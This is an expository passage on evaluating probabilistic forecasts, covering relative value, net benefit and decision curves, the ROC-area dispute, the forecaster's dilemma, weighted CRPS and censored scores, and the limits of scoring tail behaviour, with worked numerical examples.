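relative value = [28(L − C) − 72C] ÷ [51(L − C)]

This is positive as long as C/L is below 28/100, or 0.28.

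If C/L is below the base rate, the cheaper default is to protect all 2,803 times. Following Finley saves C on each of his 2,703 "no tornado" forecasts but costs L for each of the 23 misses. A perfect forecaster would have saved C in all 2,752 cases without a tornado, so

relative value = (2,703C − 23L) ÷ 2,752C

This is positive when C/L is above 23/2,703, or 0.0085. Finley's forecasts therefore benefited users with thresholds between about 0.9% and 28%. These limits are the frequencies of tornadoes after a "no tornado" forecast and after a "tornado" forecast, the two percentages that Köppen preferred to any single score.

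With L = 100, the costs over the whole season are:

| C | Cheaper default | Cost of default | Cost of following Finley | Cost with perfect forecasts | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Always protect | 1,401.5 | 2,350 | 25.5 | −0.69 |
| 1 | Always protect | 2,803 | 2,400 | 51 | 0.15 |
| 2 | Never protect | 5,100 | 2,500 | 102 | 0.52 |
| 10 | Never protect | 5,100 | 3,300 | 510 | 0.39 |
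| 20 | Never protect | 5,100 | 4,300 | 1,020 | 0.20 |
| 30 | Never protect | 5,100 | 5,300 | 1,530 | −0.06 |

Relative value peaks when C/L equals the base rate. Always protecting and never protecting then cost the same, so a user without a forecast has no better option to fall back on. Substituting 51/2,803 for C/L in either formula gives 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.523, which is Peirce's score. Peirce's score is therefore the largest share of the savings from perfect warnings that any user can get from a given set of warnings. Users with a different C/L get less. The forecasts save less than the 23 misses cost when protection is very cheap, and less than the false alarms cost when it is expensive.

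A forecaster can serve more users by giving more than one level of warning. In an earlier example, an imaginary rival to Finley had 38 hits and 472 false alarms. Suppose one forecaster issued Finley's 100 warnings as "strong" alerts and the rival's other 410 as "weak" alerts. Tornadoes followed 10 of the weak alerts, or 2.4%, so users with thresholds below 2.4% should act on both kinds and everyone else only on the strong ones. The forecasts would now benefit users with thresholds from 0.6% to 28%, and the peak relative value would rise to 0.574. A full probability forecast extends this to every threshold, which is a large part of the advantage of ensembles over a single model run.

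### Choosing which events to warn about

Relative value is the share of a perfect forecast's savings that a real forecast achieves, so the forecast with the highest relative value doesn't always save the most money. This matters when a user can also choose how severe an event must be before it counts. Suppose perfect warnings of severe storms would save a satellite operator 500 a year and real warnings would save 300. If the warnings also covered moderate storms, perfect ones would save 1,000 and real ones 400. Relative value is higher for severe storms alone (0.6 against 0.4), but the operator saves more by including the moderate ones.

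Weigel and colleagues found such differences in space weather forecasts. They measured utility as the user's total saving, which is Peirce's profit formula without the division by the number of forecasts.

In their first example, the event was a rise in high-energy electrons, which can damage satellites. A simple rule predicted a rise within three days whenever the daily average speed of the solar wind rose above 600 km/s. They applied the rule to 1,951 days of data from 1994 to 2000 and varied the electron level that counted as an event. They assumed a correct warning was worth more at higher levels, up to 15 times the cost of a false alarm. The second example used a similar rule for geomagnetic storms, measured by the Dst index, which becomes more negative as a storm strengthens.

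| Measure used to choose the event level | Best electron level (scaled units) | Best storm level (nanotesla) |
|---|---|---|
| Hits ÷ false alarms | 0.02 | −1 |
| Value score (equivalent to relative value) | 0.17 | −38 |
| Utility | 0.10 | −33 |

The ratio of hits to false alarms favoured levels so low that events were common and a correct warning was worth little. The value score came closer to the user's best choice but favoured somewhat too severe events in both examples. Weigel and colleagues therefore recommend that modellers publish how many hits, misses and false alarms occur at many event levels, so each user can apply their own costs.

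These numbers illustrate the method more than they measure the worth of real forecasts. Weigel and colleagues used made-up benefit curves, and they had so few events that the estimated savings varied erratically from one level to the next. They did not compare a model tuned to squared error with one tuned to utility. Their storm rule also failed for the storms that matter most. Following its warnings gave no net saving for any user they considered at levels beyond about −65 nanotesla, which is still a fairly common reading.

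### Net benefit and decision curves in medicine

Medical researchers reached almost the same measure by another route. In 2006 Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed decision curve analysis, which starts from the probability of disease at which a doctor would be undecided about treatment. Call this threshold t. Let b be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and h the harm of treating someone who does not. If the doctor is undecided at t, the expected benefit and harm are equal there:

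tb = (1 − t)h, so h/b = t/(1 − t)

At t = 5% the ratio h/b is 1/19, so one missed case is as bad as 19 unnecessary treatments. Counting each treated case of disease as 1 gives

net benefit = (true positives ÷ patients) − (false positives ÷ patients) × t/(1 − t)

This is Peirce's 1884 profit formula with the saving from a hit set to 1. If t is at or above the base rate, dividing net benefit by the base rate gives relative value. Net benefit and a Murphy diagram rank forecasts in the same order at every threshold.

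Take the sensitive test from the medical example of Assel and colleagues. Out of 1,000 patients, 200 are sick, and the test flags 190 of them along with 400 healthy people. At a threshold of 5%,

net benefit = 0.190 − 0.400 × 1/19 = 0.169

Treating everyone has a net benefit of 0.200 − 0.800 × 1/19, or 0.158, and treating no one has a net benefit of 0. For every 1,000 patients, using the test instead of treating everyone spares 400 healthy people an unnecessary treatment but misses 10 sick people. Missing those 10 is as bad as giving 190 unnecessary treatments, so the test's advantage is equivalent to avoiding 210 unnecessary treatments.

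A decision curve plots net benefit over the range of thresholds that doctors and patients might reasonably use. The table gives points on the curves for this test and for the second, more specific test, which flags 100 of the sick and 40 of the healthy.

| Threshold | Sensitive test | Specific test | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.182 | 0.099 | 0.184 |
| 5% | 0.169 | 0.098 | 0.158 |
| 10% | 0.146 | 0.096 | 0.111 |
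| 20% | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.019 | 0.083 | −0.143 |

Treating everyone is best below a threshold of 2.4%, the sensitive test is best from 2.4% to 20%, the specific test is best from 20% to 71%, and treating no one is best above 71%. A doctor needs only a rough idea of the threshold to choose between the tests, as long as the plausible range does not include 20%.

For rare diseases, differences in net benefit look tiny because net benefit cannot exceed the base rate. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, the maximum is 0.001. Converting the figures to cases per 100,000 people helps, as does subtracting the burden of the test if it is costly or unpleasant.

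### The dispute over the area under the ROC curve

Medical and machine-learning researchers more often compare models by the area under the ROC curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the cutoff for raising an alarm varies. The area equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen event a higher number than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting as half. A perfect model has an area of 1, and random numbers give 0.5. The area depends only on how the model ranks the cases, so miscalibration doesn't affect it.

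For a test with only two results, the area is the average of the hit rate and one minus the false-alarm rate. This is (0.95 + 0.50)/2 for the sensitive test and (0.50 + 0.95)/2 for the specific one. Both equal 0.725, although a doctor with a 5% threshold would gain far more from the sensitive test. If the specific test flagged 3% of healthy people instead of 5%, its area would rise to 0.735 and it would rank above the sensitive test. Its net benefit at the 5% threshold would still be only 0.099, compared with 0.169 for the sensitive test.

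David Hand argued in 2009 that the area has a deeper fault as a measure of costs. Suppose the probabilities are calibrated and each user acts at their own threshold. Take the avoidable cost at each threshold, as in a Murphy diagram, and weight the thresholds by how often the forecaster stated each probability. If b is now the base rate, the average is

average avoidable cost = 2b(1 − b)(1 − area)

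Ranking forecasts by area is therefore the same as ranking them by this average, but the weights come from the forecasts themselves and differ between forecasters. The Brier score uses equal weights, which are the same for every forecaster.

After recalibration, for example, the sensitive medical test gives a probability of 32% in 59% of cases and 2.4% in the other 41%, so its area reflects the losses of users with those two thresholds, in those proportions. The specific test gives 71% in 14% of cases and 12% in the rest, so its area reflects the losses of users with thresholds of 71% and 12%. The areas are equal because both averages are 0.088, but the averages describe different users. Hand proposed the H-measure, which applies the same distribution of thresholds to every model.

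Peter Flach, José Hernández-Orallo and Cèsar Ferri replied in 2011 that this inconsistency comes from Hand's assumption that users choose the best cutoff for their costs. They showed that if a user instead sets the cutoff at the number the model gives a randomly chosen case, and all cost ratios C/L are equally likely, the expected cost depends only on the area and the base rate, in the same way for every model. Other defenders point out that the area is meaningful as a measure of ranking, without reference to costs.

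Both replies are correct, but neither makes the area a good measure of clinical usefulness, because a doctor who would treat at a 5% risk does not choose a cutoff at random. The mismatch grows when events are rare. With a base rate of 0.1% and a threshold of 2%, alarms save money only if the false-alarm rate is below about 5%, even when they catch every event. The other 95% of the horizontal axis covers cutoffs this user should never apply, yet it contributes most of the area.

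In 2025, Ben Van Calster and colleagues published guidance that reviewed 32 performance measures for medical prediction models, asking whether each one is proper and whether it clearly measures either statistical performance or the consequences of decisions. F1 was the only measure that failed on both counts. They recommend that every study report the area under the ROC curve, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the disease. The area has the limited role of describing how well a model ranks patients, and the decision curve shows whether using the model would help them.

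### Measuring the value of hurricane forecasts

Relative value and net benefit both take the user's costs as given and assume the user acts on the forecast. In *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, Molina and Rudik instead used records of spending and losses. For the 31 hurricanes that struck the continental United States from 2005 to 2022, they compared wind forecasts from one to three days before landfall with federal spending and damage in each county.

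The forecasts affected preparations. Counties forecast to have hurricane-force winds received $36 million more in federal money for protection than counties forecast to have weaker winds. To measure the harm from errors, Molina and Rudik compared counties with similar actual winds and rainfall but different forecast errors, because stronger hurricanes cause more damage and are harder to forecast. Underestimating the wind speed by 10 metres per second raised damage by $177 million per county, about 10% of the county's annual economic output, and added $23 million to federal spending on recovery.

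The next step was to value a reduction in the forecast's uncertainty, including protection costs that nobody recorded. In Molina and Rudik's model, people choose the amount of protection that minimizes their expected total cost. A very small change in that amount then makes no difference to the expected total, because the extra cost of protection and the reduction in damage cancel out. This allows the value to be estimated from damage and recovery costs alone. If forecast errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then

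value of reducing σ by a small unit = 2σβ

where β is the average increase in damage and recovery costs for each unit of squared error. Molina and Rudik estimate β at $5.2 million per county and hurricane. At the average level of uncertainty, this makes a reduction of 1 metre per second in σ worth about $15 million.

Squared error is therefore a useful guide to cost in this setting, but only in some places. All of the estimated value came from counties that had hurricane-force winds. In most of the data the wind was far weaker, and errors there had little effect on costs. A forecasting system could lower its average squared error over all counties by making its inland forecasts more accurate, without reducing the damage on the coast.

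Forecasts improved much faster after 2007, when Congress required a national programme to improve them. Molina and Rudik estimate that the improvements since then reduced the total cost of hurricanes by 23%, or about $2 billion per hurricane. A February 2026 version of the paper puts the saving at 19% and the damage from a 10-metre-per-second underestimate at $220 million, so the exact figures are less certain than the overall pattern. The estimated saving also depends on their assumption that forecasts would otherwise have kept improving at the earlier rate of about 0.4% a year.

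Underestimates raised damage and recovery costs substantially, while overestimates reduced damage slightly. Molina and Rudik warn against exaggerating forecasts to reduce damage. Their damage figures leave out much of what people spend on unnecessary protection, such as evacuations and emergency supplies, and repeated exaggeration could lead people to ignore later warnings.

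## 2011 to 2017: giving extreme outcomes more weight in a score

In the hurricane study, all of the estimated value of better forecasts came from counties that had hurricane-force winds. That result might seem to justify scoring forecasters only on cases where the extreme event happened, as the public often does. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) note in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that economists who had predicted the 2007–08 financial crisis gained a reputation for superior foresight. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

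If people judge forecasters only after disasters, a forecaster who always predicts disaster will look good. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma.

### Scoring only the extreme cases

They demonstrated the problem with 10,000 simulated cases. Each outcome was the sum of a signal that a good forecaster could know and unpredictable noise. Both were normally distributed with a mean of 0. The signal had a variance of 1/3 and the noise 2/3, so the outcomes had a variance of 1. The "perfect" forecaster knew the signal and forecast it. The "unconditional" forecaster knew only the long-run distribution and always forecast 0. The "extremist" knew the signal but always added 2.5 to it.

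| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, top 5% of outcomes | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist's squared error is ten times the perfect forecaster's over all cases, but the extremist has the lower error on the top 5% of outcomes. The ranking also reverses when each forecaster gives a whole distribution and is scored with the CRPS.

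Outcomes in the top 5% are mostly cases where the noise happened to be high. The signal supplies a third of the variance, so it averages y/3 among cases with an outcome of y. The top 5% of outcomes average about 2.1. For these outcomes, the perfect forecast averages 0.7, which is 1.4 too low, though the forecaster made no mistake because nobody could have known the noise. The extremist's forecast averages 3.2, which is only 1.1 too high.

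The reversal therefore depends on how predictable the outcomes are. If noise makes up a share s of the variance, the perfect forecast falls short of an outcome y by sy on average, and the extremist overshoots by 2.5 − sy. Over the top 5% of outcomes, the extremist has the smaller mean squared error only when s is above about 0.61. The dilemma is worst for events that forecasters can barely predict, such as earthquakes and recessions.

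The same bias affects everyday forecasts. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that sells out of strawberries by midday and then asks whether the forecaster predicted the demand. On such days even a calibrated forecast will usually look too low. Lerch and colleagues also cite a 2010 study by Denrell and Fang, which found that economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey who did better on the extreme cases tended to do worse overall.

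Selecting cases by the forecast avoids this bias. In the 5% of simulated cases with the highest signal, the average outcome equals the average perfect forecast, and the extremist's forecasts are still 2.5 too high. The expected squared errors are 0.67 for the perfect forecasts and 6.92 for the extremist's, almost the same as for all cases. This works because the selection uses only what a forecaster could have known in advance, which is unrelated to the noise.

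Evaluators could use a benchmark model to choose which cases to score, so that forecasters cannot avoid a difficult case by forecasting something mild. But this leaves out disasters that the benchmark failed to predict, so it cannot replace a score over all cases.

### Why multiplying by a weight fails

A less drastic idea is to keep every case but multiply the score by a larger number when the outcome is extreme. This also rewards exaggeration. For a yes-or-no event, suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q and states p, and the evaluator multiplies the squared error by w whenever the event happens. The forecaster then expects

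wq(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

With w = 1, this is the ordinary Brier score, and the best report is p = q. With any other w, the best report is

p = wq ÷ (wq + 1 − q)

If events count 50 times as much as non-events (w = 50), a forecaster who believes the probability of an event is 1% gets the best expected score by reporting 34%. If the evaluator scores only the events, false alarms carry no penalty, so the best report is always 100%.

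Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, proved the general result. If an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y, a forecaster who believes the outcome has density g does best by reporting w(y)g(y), rescaled to integrate to 1, rather than g.

A user with C = 2 and L = 100 loses 49 times as much from a miss as from a false alarm. The avoidable cost of a protect-or-not decision weights the two errors in that ratio and is still proper, because the user also acts at a lower probability, 2%. The unequal costs belong in this decision threshold. Multiplying the squared error by 49 when the event occurs leaves the threshold out and gives the forecaster a reason to inflate the probability.

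### The threshold-weighted CRPS

Gneiting and Ranjan's solution adds weights to the CRPS. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or lower, and let I(z) be 1 if it was and 0 if it was higher. The ordinary CRPS adds up the Brier score (F(z) − I(z))² equally over every level z. A weighted scoring rule can give some levels more weight than others:

threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − I(z))² dz

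The "threshold" in the name is the level z of the outcome, not the probability at which a user acts. The score is proper because forecasters get the best expected Brier score at every level by reporting the F(z) they believe, and multiplying by a weight fixed in advance does not change that. Every case counts, including those where nothing extreme happened, so false alarms still worsen the score. scoringrules' *Weighted scoring rules*, a software guide, traces the idea of giving more weight to regions of interest back to 1976 and to Matheson and Winkler, who introduced the CRPS.

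The simplest choice is a weight of 1 above some level r and 0 below it. Using this weight is equivalent to replacing every value below r with r, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then computing the ordinary CRPS (*Weighted scoringRules*, 2023).

Suppose a homeowner's cellar floods when more than 40 mm of rain falls in a day. Out of 1,000 days, 900 are settled and dry, and 100 are unsettled. Of the unsettled days, 20 stay dry, 75 bring 10 mm and 5 bring 60 mm. Forecasters A and B both recognize the settled days and forecast no rain. On unsettled days they give these probabilities:

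| Forecaster | 0 mm | 10 mm | 60 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| B | 20% | 79% | 1% |

Forecaster A is right about heavy rain but wrong about light rain. Forecaster B is nearly right about light rain but understates heavy rain. A third forecaster, the alarmist, predicts 60 mm every day.

On an unsettled day with 60 mm of rain, A's CRPS is 10 × 0.5² + 50 × 0.95², or 47.6. The 10 and 50 are the widths of the intervals from 0 to 10 mm and from 10 to 60 mm. With a weight of 1 above 40 mm and 0 below, only the 20 mm between 40 and 60 mm count, and the score is 20 × 0.95², or 18.05. On an unsettled day without heavy rain, A's weighted score is 20 × 0.05², or 0.05. Protecting the cellar costs 2 and a flood costs 100.

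| Forecaster | Summed CRPS, all days | Summed CRPS, 60 mm days only | Summed weighted CRPS | User's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 487.5 | 238.1 | 95.0 | 200 |
| B | 405.5 | 247.0 | 98.2 | 500 |
| Alarmist | 58,950 | 0 | 19,900 | 2,000 |

The ordinary CRPS ranks B first because B is better on light rain, which does not affect the cellar. Scoring only the days with heavy rain puts the alarmist first. The weighted CRPS gives the same order as the user's costs, although its scores for A and B differ by only 3%.

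In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the weighted CRPS also restored the correct ranking of the forecasters. With the weight on outcomes above 1.64, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018, the unconditional forecaster 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. The first two scores are close because knowing the signal helps little in predicting such high outcomes.

If the weight is exactly 0 below r, two forecasts that agree above r get the same score, however bad one of them is below r. Lerch and colleagues suggest a weight that rises smoothly through r instead.

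### The censored logarithmic score

Economists had run into the same problem with the logarithmic score, which for a numerical outcome is minus the logarithm of the density the forecast gave the observed value. A bank cares mostly about large losses, so some researchers had multiplied the score by a weight that depended on the outcome. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011) explain in *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails* that this weighting favours any forecast with more probability in the tail, the part of the distribution that holds the extreme values.

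A Student t distribution can have the same variance as a standard normal distribution but fatter tails. At −3, the t density is 0.0077 and the normal density is 0.0044, and the t density is higher everywhere below about −2.5. If the score counts only outcomes below −2.5, the t forecast can never score worse than the normal forecast, even when the data come from the normal distribution. Diks and colleagues simulated 10,000 series of 2,000 normal outcomes each and found that the t forecast almost always got the better weighted score.

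They proposed two replacements, which treat each outcome as arriving in two stages. We first learn whether it is in the tail and then, if it is, exactly where. For a forecast with density f and tail probability P:

- The conditional score is −ln(f(y)/P) for an outcome y in the tail, and 0 otherwise. It judges only the shape of the forecast within the tail.
- The censored score is −ln f(y) for an outcome in the tail, and −ln(1 − P) otherwise. It judges the tail's shape and its total probability.

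The censored score is proper because it is the ordinary logarithmic score for data in which all outcomes outside the tail have been merged into one. The conditional score is proper too, but not strictly. Suppose the true tail probability is 5%, and several forecasters all have the right shape within the tail but state different values of P. Leaving out the part of the score that depends on the shape, which is the same for all of them, their expected scores are:

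| Stated P | Weight × logarithmic score | Conditional score | Censored score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.230 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 5% | 0.150 | 0 | 0.199 |
| 50% | 0.035 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | infinite |

The simple weighted score gives its best result to the forecaster who is certain of disaster. The conditional score gives all four forecasters the same result, which makes it a poor choice for anyone who needs to know how likely a disaster is. Only the censored score gives its best result to the forecaster who puts the chance of disaster at 5%. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) shows that adding any strictly proper score for whether the outcome will be in the tail fixes the conditional score. Adding the logarithmic score produces the censored score.

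In a 2008 draft of their article, Diks and colleagues compared two models of daily returns on the S&P 500 share index, using 5,115 forecasts. The models differed only in their random shocks, which followed a t distribution in one and the fatter-tailed Laplace distribution in the other. On the worst 5% and 1% of returns, the Laplace model did better under the simple weighted score, while the t model did better under the conditional and censored scores, though the evidence from the censored score was somewhat weaker.

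The frequency of large losses suggests the t model was better. Returns fell below the t model's 5% and 1% quantiles on very nearly 5% and 1% of days. They fell below the Laplace model's quantiles much less often, so a bank using that model would have overstated its risk and paid for too much protection.

### Forecasts of US growth and inflation

Lerch and colleagues looked for the forecaster's dilemma in real forecasts of quarterly US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. They compared four statistical models, two simple and two joint. The simple models used only past values of the series being forecast, while the joint models also used the other series, along with unemployment and a short-term interest rate. Each type had a fixed version and a version whose coefficients and volatility could change over time. They counted quarters as extreme if growth was below 0.1% or inflation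 was above 0.98%, and each threshold picked out about a tenth of the quarters.

The scores for current-quarter forecasts were:

| Model | Growth: CRPS | Growth: extreme quarters only | Growth: weighted CRPS | Inflation: CRPS | Inflation: extreme quarters only | Inflation: weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, fixed | 0.330 | 0.654 | 0.062 | 0.167 | 0.214 | 0.026 |
| Simple, changing | 0.292 | 0.659 | 0.052 | 0.143 | 0.236 | 0.018 |
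| Joint, fixed | 0.385 | 0.827 | 0.062 | 0.170 | 0.203 | 0.027 |
| Joint, changing | 0.359 | 0.798 | 0.059 | 0.162 | 0.302 | 0.022 |

The simple changing model had the best ordinary and weighted CRPS for both series. When only the extreme quarters were scored, it did worse than the simple fixed model for growth and worse than both fixed models for inflation. Scoring only those quarters also made all four models look better at forecasting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter. The simple fixed model's score improved from 0.214 to 0.157 at the longer range, which is hard to believe because forecasts made a year ahead are based on less information.

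The weighted CRPS barely changed the models' ranking and made the differences between them less statistically certain. With only about ten extreme quarters for each series, the study is better evidence against selecting by outcome than for weighting.

### Whether weighting helps to find the better forecast

A difference in average scores may be due to luck. The usual check, the Diebold–Mariano test, divides the average difference by its standard error. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. One might expect the test to have more power to detect differences in the tail when the score concentrates there.

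Lerch and colleagues argue that it often has less. Their argument rests on a theorem that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933. Suppose the data come from one of two known distributions, with densities f₀ and f₁. Among all tests that wrongly reject f₀ with a given probability, the most powerful one compares

Σ ln f₁(y) − Σ ln f₀(y)

with a cutoff. This sum is the difference between the two forecasts' unweighted logarithmic scores. A test that ignores part of the data cannot have more power, even if the user cares only about the tail.

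This is because ordinary outcomes can also be evidence about the tail. The t distribution in the earlier example has fatter tails than the normal but also a higher peak: its density at zero is 0.49, compared with 0.40 for the normal. Many outcomes near zero therefore help show which distribution is right, and so how fat its tails are.

In earlier simulations by Diks and colleagues, power seemed to rise as the score concentrated on more extreme outcomes. But they had used larger samples for more extreme tails, to keep the expected number of outcomes in the tail at five. This takes about 32 cases for a tail below −1 and about 800 for one below −2.5. When Lerch and colleagues applied the unweighted logarithmic score to the same samples, it had much higher power than the weighted scores for the more extreme tails.

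They then tried a setting that should have suited weighted scores better. The candidates were a normal distribution, a distribution with a heavier upper tail, and an equal mixture of the two. All three were identical below zero, and each sample had 100 outcomes. The truth was either the normal or the heavy-tailed distribution, and a good test should prefer the mixture to the incorrect one because the mixture is closer to the truth. As the level rose, tests using the weighted CRPS and the censored score became better at this when the truth was normal. When the truth was heavy-tailed, their power fell towards zero and they increasingly preferred the normal distribution.

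This happens because a sample often contains no outcomes above a very high level. If the chance of an extreme outcome is one in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that none will occur in 100 cases. When none occur, a forecaster who says "never" gets a perfect censored score of 0, while one who correctly states 0.1% gets a total of 0.1. The trivial forecast therefore scores better nine times out of ten, even though the score is strictly proper and "never" has an infinite expected score.

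The case for weighting is strongest when neither forecast is entirely right. The Neyman–Pearson theorem assumes that one of them is, but A and B in the cellar example are both partly wrong. B has the better unweighted logarithmic score, at 0.73 per unsettled day against 0.89 for A, because it is better on light rain, but A has the better censored score, at 0.20 against 0.24. With more data, a test based on the unweighted score would only favor B more strongly, even though using B costs this user more.

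Weighted CRPS needs more data than ordinary CRPS to distinguish the two forecasters. If days are independent, the expected difference in ordinary CRPS reaches twice its standard error after about 36 unsettled days, while the difference in weighted CRPS takes about 475. With one unsettled day in ten, ordinary CRPS takes about a year to reach that threshold, but it favors the wrong forecaster for the cellar. Weighted CRPS favors the right one but takes about 13 years.

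*Localizing strictly proper scoring rules*, a 2025 working paper, extends censoring, a method of weighting, to other proper scores. It argues that the information censoring keeps gives tests on a region of interest more power.

### Choosing the weight from a user's costs

Researchers often place the weight on outcomes above a round percentile, such as the 95th, but a user's losses need not change in any particular way at that point. Diks and colleagues suggest taking the level from an existing policy, such as a central bank's inflation target or a bank's limit on losses, and using the data only if there is no such policy.

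A user's costs determine the decision threshold C/L as well as the outcome level that matters. Like the Brier score, the CRPS gives all values of C/L equal weight. The threshold-weighted CRPS changes the weight on outcome levels but still treats all values of C/L equally. Gneiting and Ranjan also proposed a quantile-weighted version, which changes the weight on C/L instead. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) notes that combining the two would be straightforward.

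Suppose a company has two warehouses on a riverbank, one 1 metre above the normal water level and the other 3 metres above it. Emptying either one costs 100. A flood would cost 500 at the lower warehouse and 5,000 at the upper one. The company should empty the lower warehouse when the chance of water above 1 metre exceeds 20%, and the upper one when the chance of water above 3 metres exceeds 2%. The score that matches its costs is the sum of two avoidable costs:

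- At 1 metre, a false alarm costs 100 and a miss costs 400.
- At 3 metres, a false alarm costs 100 and a miss costs 4,900.

This score is proper because each part is proper. If the evaluator knew the losses but not the cost of emptying the warehouses, a threshold-weighted CRPS with ten times as much weight at 3 metres as at 1 metre would be a reasonable substitute. *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (2025) applies the same principle to profits. Its downstream score is what a user earns from the decision that would be best if the forecast were true.

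Using the user's actual threshold can also shorten the time needed to compare forecasts. In the cellar example, comparing A and B by the homeowner's costs still takes about 210 unsettled days, or nearly six years of forecasts, but that is less than half as many as it takes to reach the same level of confidence with the weighted CRPS. A and B lead to different decisions only for users with thresholds between 1% and 5%, a small part of the range that the weighted CRPS averages over.

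## 2019 onward: what scores cannot show about the tail of a distribution

A weighted score can compare forecasts of rain above 40 mm, but an engineer designing a dam needs to know about rain heavier than any on record. The chance of such rain depends on how quickly the probabilities fall as the amount rises. Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, imagine two distributions of water levels, both with a median of 1 metre. Once in 100 years, the water exceeds 99 metres under one distribution and 138 metres under the other. Once in 1,000 years, it exceeds 999 metres under the first and 1,744 metres under the second.

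The two distributions differ in their tail index, γ, which is 1 for the first and 1.1 for the second. For a heavy-tailed outcome Y, the tail index is the number for which

P(Y > xt) ÷ P(Y > t) → x^(−1/γ), as t grows without limit

Far out in the tail, doubling the level cuts the probability to a quarter if γ is 0.5, and to a sixteenth if γ is 0.25. Exponential tails, which fall faster than any power of the level, have an index of 0. (Some authors use the name "tail index" for 1/γ.)

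### A wrong tail with a nearly perfect score

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that for every proper score and every true distribution, some forecasts with too heavy a tail have expected scores as close as we like to the best possible.

To state this formally, let S(F, G) be the expected score of forecast F when the outcomes follow distribution G. Suppose S is proper, its expected values are finite, and some distribution H has a higher tail index than G. Then for every positive ε, however small, there is a forecast F with the tail index of H for which

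S(F, G) − S(G, G) ≤ ε

The proof mixes a small share λ of H into the true distribution, so F = (1 − λ)G + λH. The probabilities under H fall more slowly than those under G, so H eventually dominates the tail of F, however small λ is. F therefore has the tail index of H. Its expected score is close to the best for the following reason:

- If outcomes followed F, a share λ of them would come from H and the rest from G, so S(F, F) = (1 − λ)S(F, G) + λS(F, H).
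- Because S is proper, S(F, F) is no larger than S(G, F), which equals (1 − λ)S(G, G) + λS(G, H).
- For the same reason, S(F, H) is no smaller than S(H, H).

Combining these gives

S(F, G) − S(G, G) ≤ [λ/(1 − λ)] × [S(G, H) − S(H, H)]

The last bracket does not depend on λ, so the right-hand side shrinks to zero as λ does.

For example, suppose the probability of exceeding a level x, for x of 1 or more, is x⁻⁴ under G and x⁻² under H. The tail indices are 0.25 and 0.5. A forecast with λ = 1% gives these probabilities:

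| Level | True probability | Forecast probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.25% | 6.44% | 1.03 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.0199% | 2 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 990,000 | 101 |

The forecast overstates the probability of exceeding 100 about a hundredfold, but its expected CRPS is only 0.004% worse than that of the true distribution. Giving weight only to levels above 10 raises the difference to 0.01%. The expected difference in ordinary CRPS reaches twice its standard error after about 170,000 independent outcomes.

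Asking forecasters for the tail index itself does not help because the index is not elicitable, meaning that no score makes the true index the only best report. If such a score existed, reporting 0.25 would score better than reporting 0.5 when outcomes follow G, whose index is 0.25, and worse when they follow H, whose index is 0.5. The advantage would shift steadily from 0.25 to 0.5 as we mixed more of H into G, so the two reports would tie at some mixture. But any mixture that includes some of H has an index of 0.5, so 0.5 should score strictly better there, which contradicts the tie.

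The variance is not elicitable either, but an evaluator can solve this by also asking for the mean. Brehmer and Strokorb show that no finite list of ordinary elicitable quantities, such as means and quantiles, is enough to determine the tail index or the largest value an outcome can take.

Using many scores at once fails too, as Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, proved. Suppose that for every forecast with a heavier tail than G, at least one score in a collection gives it a loss of ε or more when G is true. This must hold for every mixture of G and H. By the inequality above, some score in the collection must then have

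S(G, H) − S(H, H) ≥ ε(1 − λ)/λ

The right-hand side is 999ε when λ is 0.001, and it grows without limit as λ shrinks. If H were the truth, forecast G's worst loss would therefore be infinite, even if H's tail were only slightly heavier. Allen and colleagues call such a collection "all or nothing", and it is useless for ranking imperfect forecasts.

### The CRPS and the extremist forecasters

Taillardat and colleagues had already found this weakness in the CRPS and its weighted versions. Their construction keeps the true distribution up to a high level u and replaces everything above u with a different tail. The expected loss in CRPS is

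P(Y > u)² × ∫ (difference between the two distributions of the excess over u)²

If outcomes exceed u 0.1% of the time, the first factor is one in a million. The loss tends to zero as u rises, and the new tail can be lighter or heavier than the true one.

They also simulated a million cases, each with an exponentially distributed outcome whose mean varied from case to case. Pooled, the outcomes had a heavy tail with an index of 0.25. The "ideal" forecaster knew the mean in each case, and the "climatological" forecaster always gave the long-run distribution. The "extremists" knew the mean but multiplied it by a constant.

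| Forecaster | Average CRPS, relative to the ideal forecaster |
|---|---|
| Ideal | 100% |
| Extremist, mean × 1.1 | 100.5% |
| Extremist, mean × 1.4 | 106.7% |
| Climatological | 114.3% |
| Extremist, mean × 1.8 | 122.9% |

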